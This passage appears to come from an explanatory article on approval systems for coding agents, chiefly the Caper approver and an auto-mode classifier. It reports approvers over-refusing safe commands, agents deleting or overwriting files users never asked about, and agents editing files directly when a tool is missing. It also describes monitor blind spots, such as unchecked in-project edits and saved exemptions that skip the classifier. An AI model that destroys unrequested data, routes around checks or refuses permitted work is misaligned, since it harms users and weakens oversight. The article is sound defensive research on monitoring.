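Caper's *d*′ is about 3.3, but this is rough because Caper blocked only one twin. The auto mode row tests Anthropic's rules and design with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Anthropic's own model might block more or less often, but it would still lack the deciding fact.

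Wu and colleagues also varied what Caper's own approver received.

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The approver that had only the conversation and the command prevented much of this harm by refusing most commands, including 63 of the 102 twins. For the second row, a model read the command and the files it refers to and predicted what would happen. Predictions reduced harm but not false blocking, because the approver was still unsure and kept refusing. Harm differed by only four tasks between predicted and observed effects, which could be chance.

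These tasks come from only 13 small projects, and the harm is always a deleted or overwritten file that the user never mentioned. Each system ran each task once. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the harm rate was 19.7% without an approver, 14.8% with auto mode, and 6.7% with Caper. But Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands, and the agent completed 48.6% of tasks safely, down from 57.4% without an approver. SABER has no safe twins, so nobody can tell how many of those refusals were mistakes, and Caper's 1.0% false denial rate on the narrower tasks may not hold in ordinary work.

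### Inattention and missing information

Approvers that judge by text fail on the twins because they never see the deciding fact. Most of Anthropic's testers, however, approved the dangerous command even though it was in the prompt. Some systematic errors come from inattention and others from information that neither the person nor the model received, and better evidence corrects only the second kind.

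Familiarity can lead people to approve a command when they can't see what it does, or when they could have checked but didn't. People who approve `npm test` never see the script it runs, whereas players in the browser game could have read what `npm run analyze` does. A classifier that misreads a user's consent makes an error closer to the players'. It doesn't get tired, but it already has the message in which the user said nothing about force-pushing.

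An auditor can test whether approvers' errors come from missing information or from inattention and poor judgment by showing them pairs of twin commands, one safe and one harmful, first with the ordinary prompt and then with an effects report. If approvers refuse both twins equally often at first but only the harmful one once they have the report, they were missing information. If they still approve harmful commands with the report in view, that suggests inattention or poor judgment. One example is a weaker model that Wu and colleagues tried as Caper's approver. The report cut its refusals of safe twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm didn't fall (it occurred in 25.5% of tasks without the report and 33.3% with it).

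When two requests have the same text but only one is harmful, people who see only the text approve both at the same rate. A developer therefore can't work out from the approval log which request was harmful, even by correcting the labels. If the developer shows approvers a report of each request's effects and stores it with their decision, later records can contain the missing information.

### Blind spots in the rules

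Written rules cover the dangers their writers thought of. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project, on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the shell. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were such edits, and the classifier never checked them. When these edits are counted, auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions. Agents edited files directly when the usual command-line tool wasn't available. Caper has a similar gap because it checks only shell commands.

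A mistaken approval can also persist after the switch to written rules, because auto mode still applies the user's saved rules. If a user once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test`, that command skips the classifier. Anthropic provides a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

The best defense of written rules is that people can read and repair them, whereas a learned approver's blind spots are not written down. At least seven later versions of Claude Code added to the list of blocked actions that Anthropic publishes. One addition covers disabling a test that protects access control, and another covers links that carry private content to public sharing sites. Each repair reaches every user who installs the update and keeps the default rules. But the long list of additions also shows how much the first version left out.

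### Effects that nobody can undo

Restoring a snapshot brings back deleted files, but it can't recall an email or a payment. *Cordon* (2026) explains that an early check can stop an action before it does damage, while a later check has more behavior to judge but may come too late. Its design groups an agent's actions into one task and puts a checkpoint before any of them becomes irreversible.

Caper avoids the problem by disconnecting the network. The report still shows where a command tried to connect and which files it had read, so the approver can judge an attempted transfer before any data leaves. This works less well when the command needs a real response from outside to continue. A trial run can also differ from a later one because some programs' behavior depends on the time or the machine. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against an attacker who adapts to it.

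*Parallax* (2026), which also relies on snapshots, recommends human approval for irreversible actions with outside effects. This is practical only if there are few such actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 crossed the boundary of the agent's isolated workspace. Asking a person about all 720 would bring back the fatigue that automation is meant to prevent. The automatic reviewer refused seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user about three. A developer could have the agent also ask about the few actions that nobody can reverse, and show the user the exact recipient and content.

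### Someone must still define what is acceptable

An effects report can show that a command deleted a folder, but not whether the user wanted it deleted. In one version of the twin test, Caper's approver saw only the command and the report, without the user's request, and did better than with the full conversation (1.0% harm and no false denials). It didn't need the request because no user in those tasks had asked for the damage, but in real work a user may have asked for the same folder to be deleted.

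Even specialists disagree about which actions are acceptable. Three security experts labeled the 200 contexts written for Jing and colleagues' study, each with a stated policy, and were unanimous on 186. Discussion of the other 14 overturned three majority decisions. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's definition of harm after finding that it counted removing expired database rows, for example, as destroying data. The revision lowered every system's harm rate. Caper's rate, the lowest under both definitions, fell from 9.0% to 6.7%.

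Training on past approvals doesn't avoid this problem, because it leaves the definition to whoever gave those approvals. With written rules, the person responsible for a database can at least read the definition and object to it. But in auto mode, one developer's exception can override an ordinary block rule set by the company, so a limit that must always hold belongs among the rules that allow no exceptions.

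Observed effects make the remaining question easier for a person to answer. Most users can say whether they meant to delete three tables, even though few can say whether a migration command is safe.
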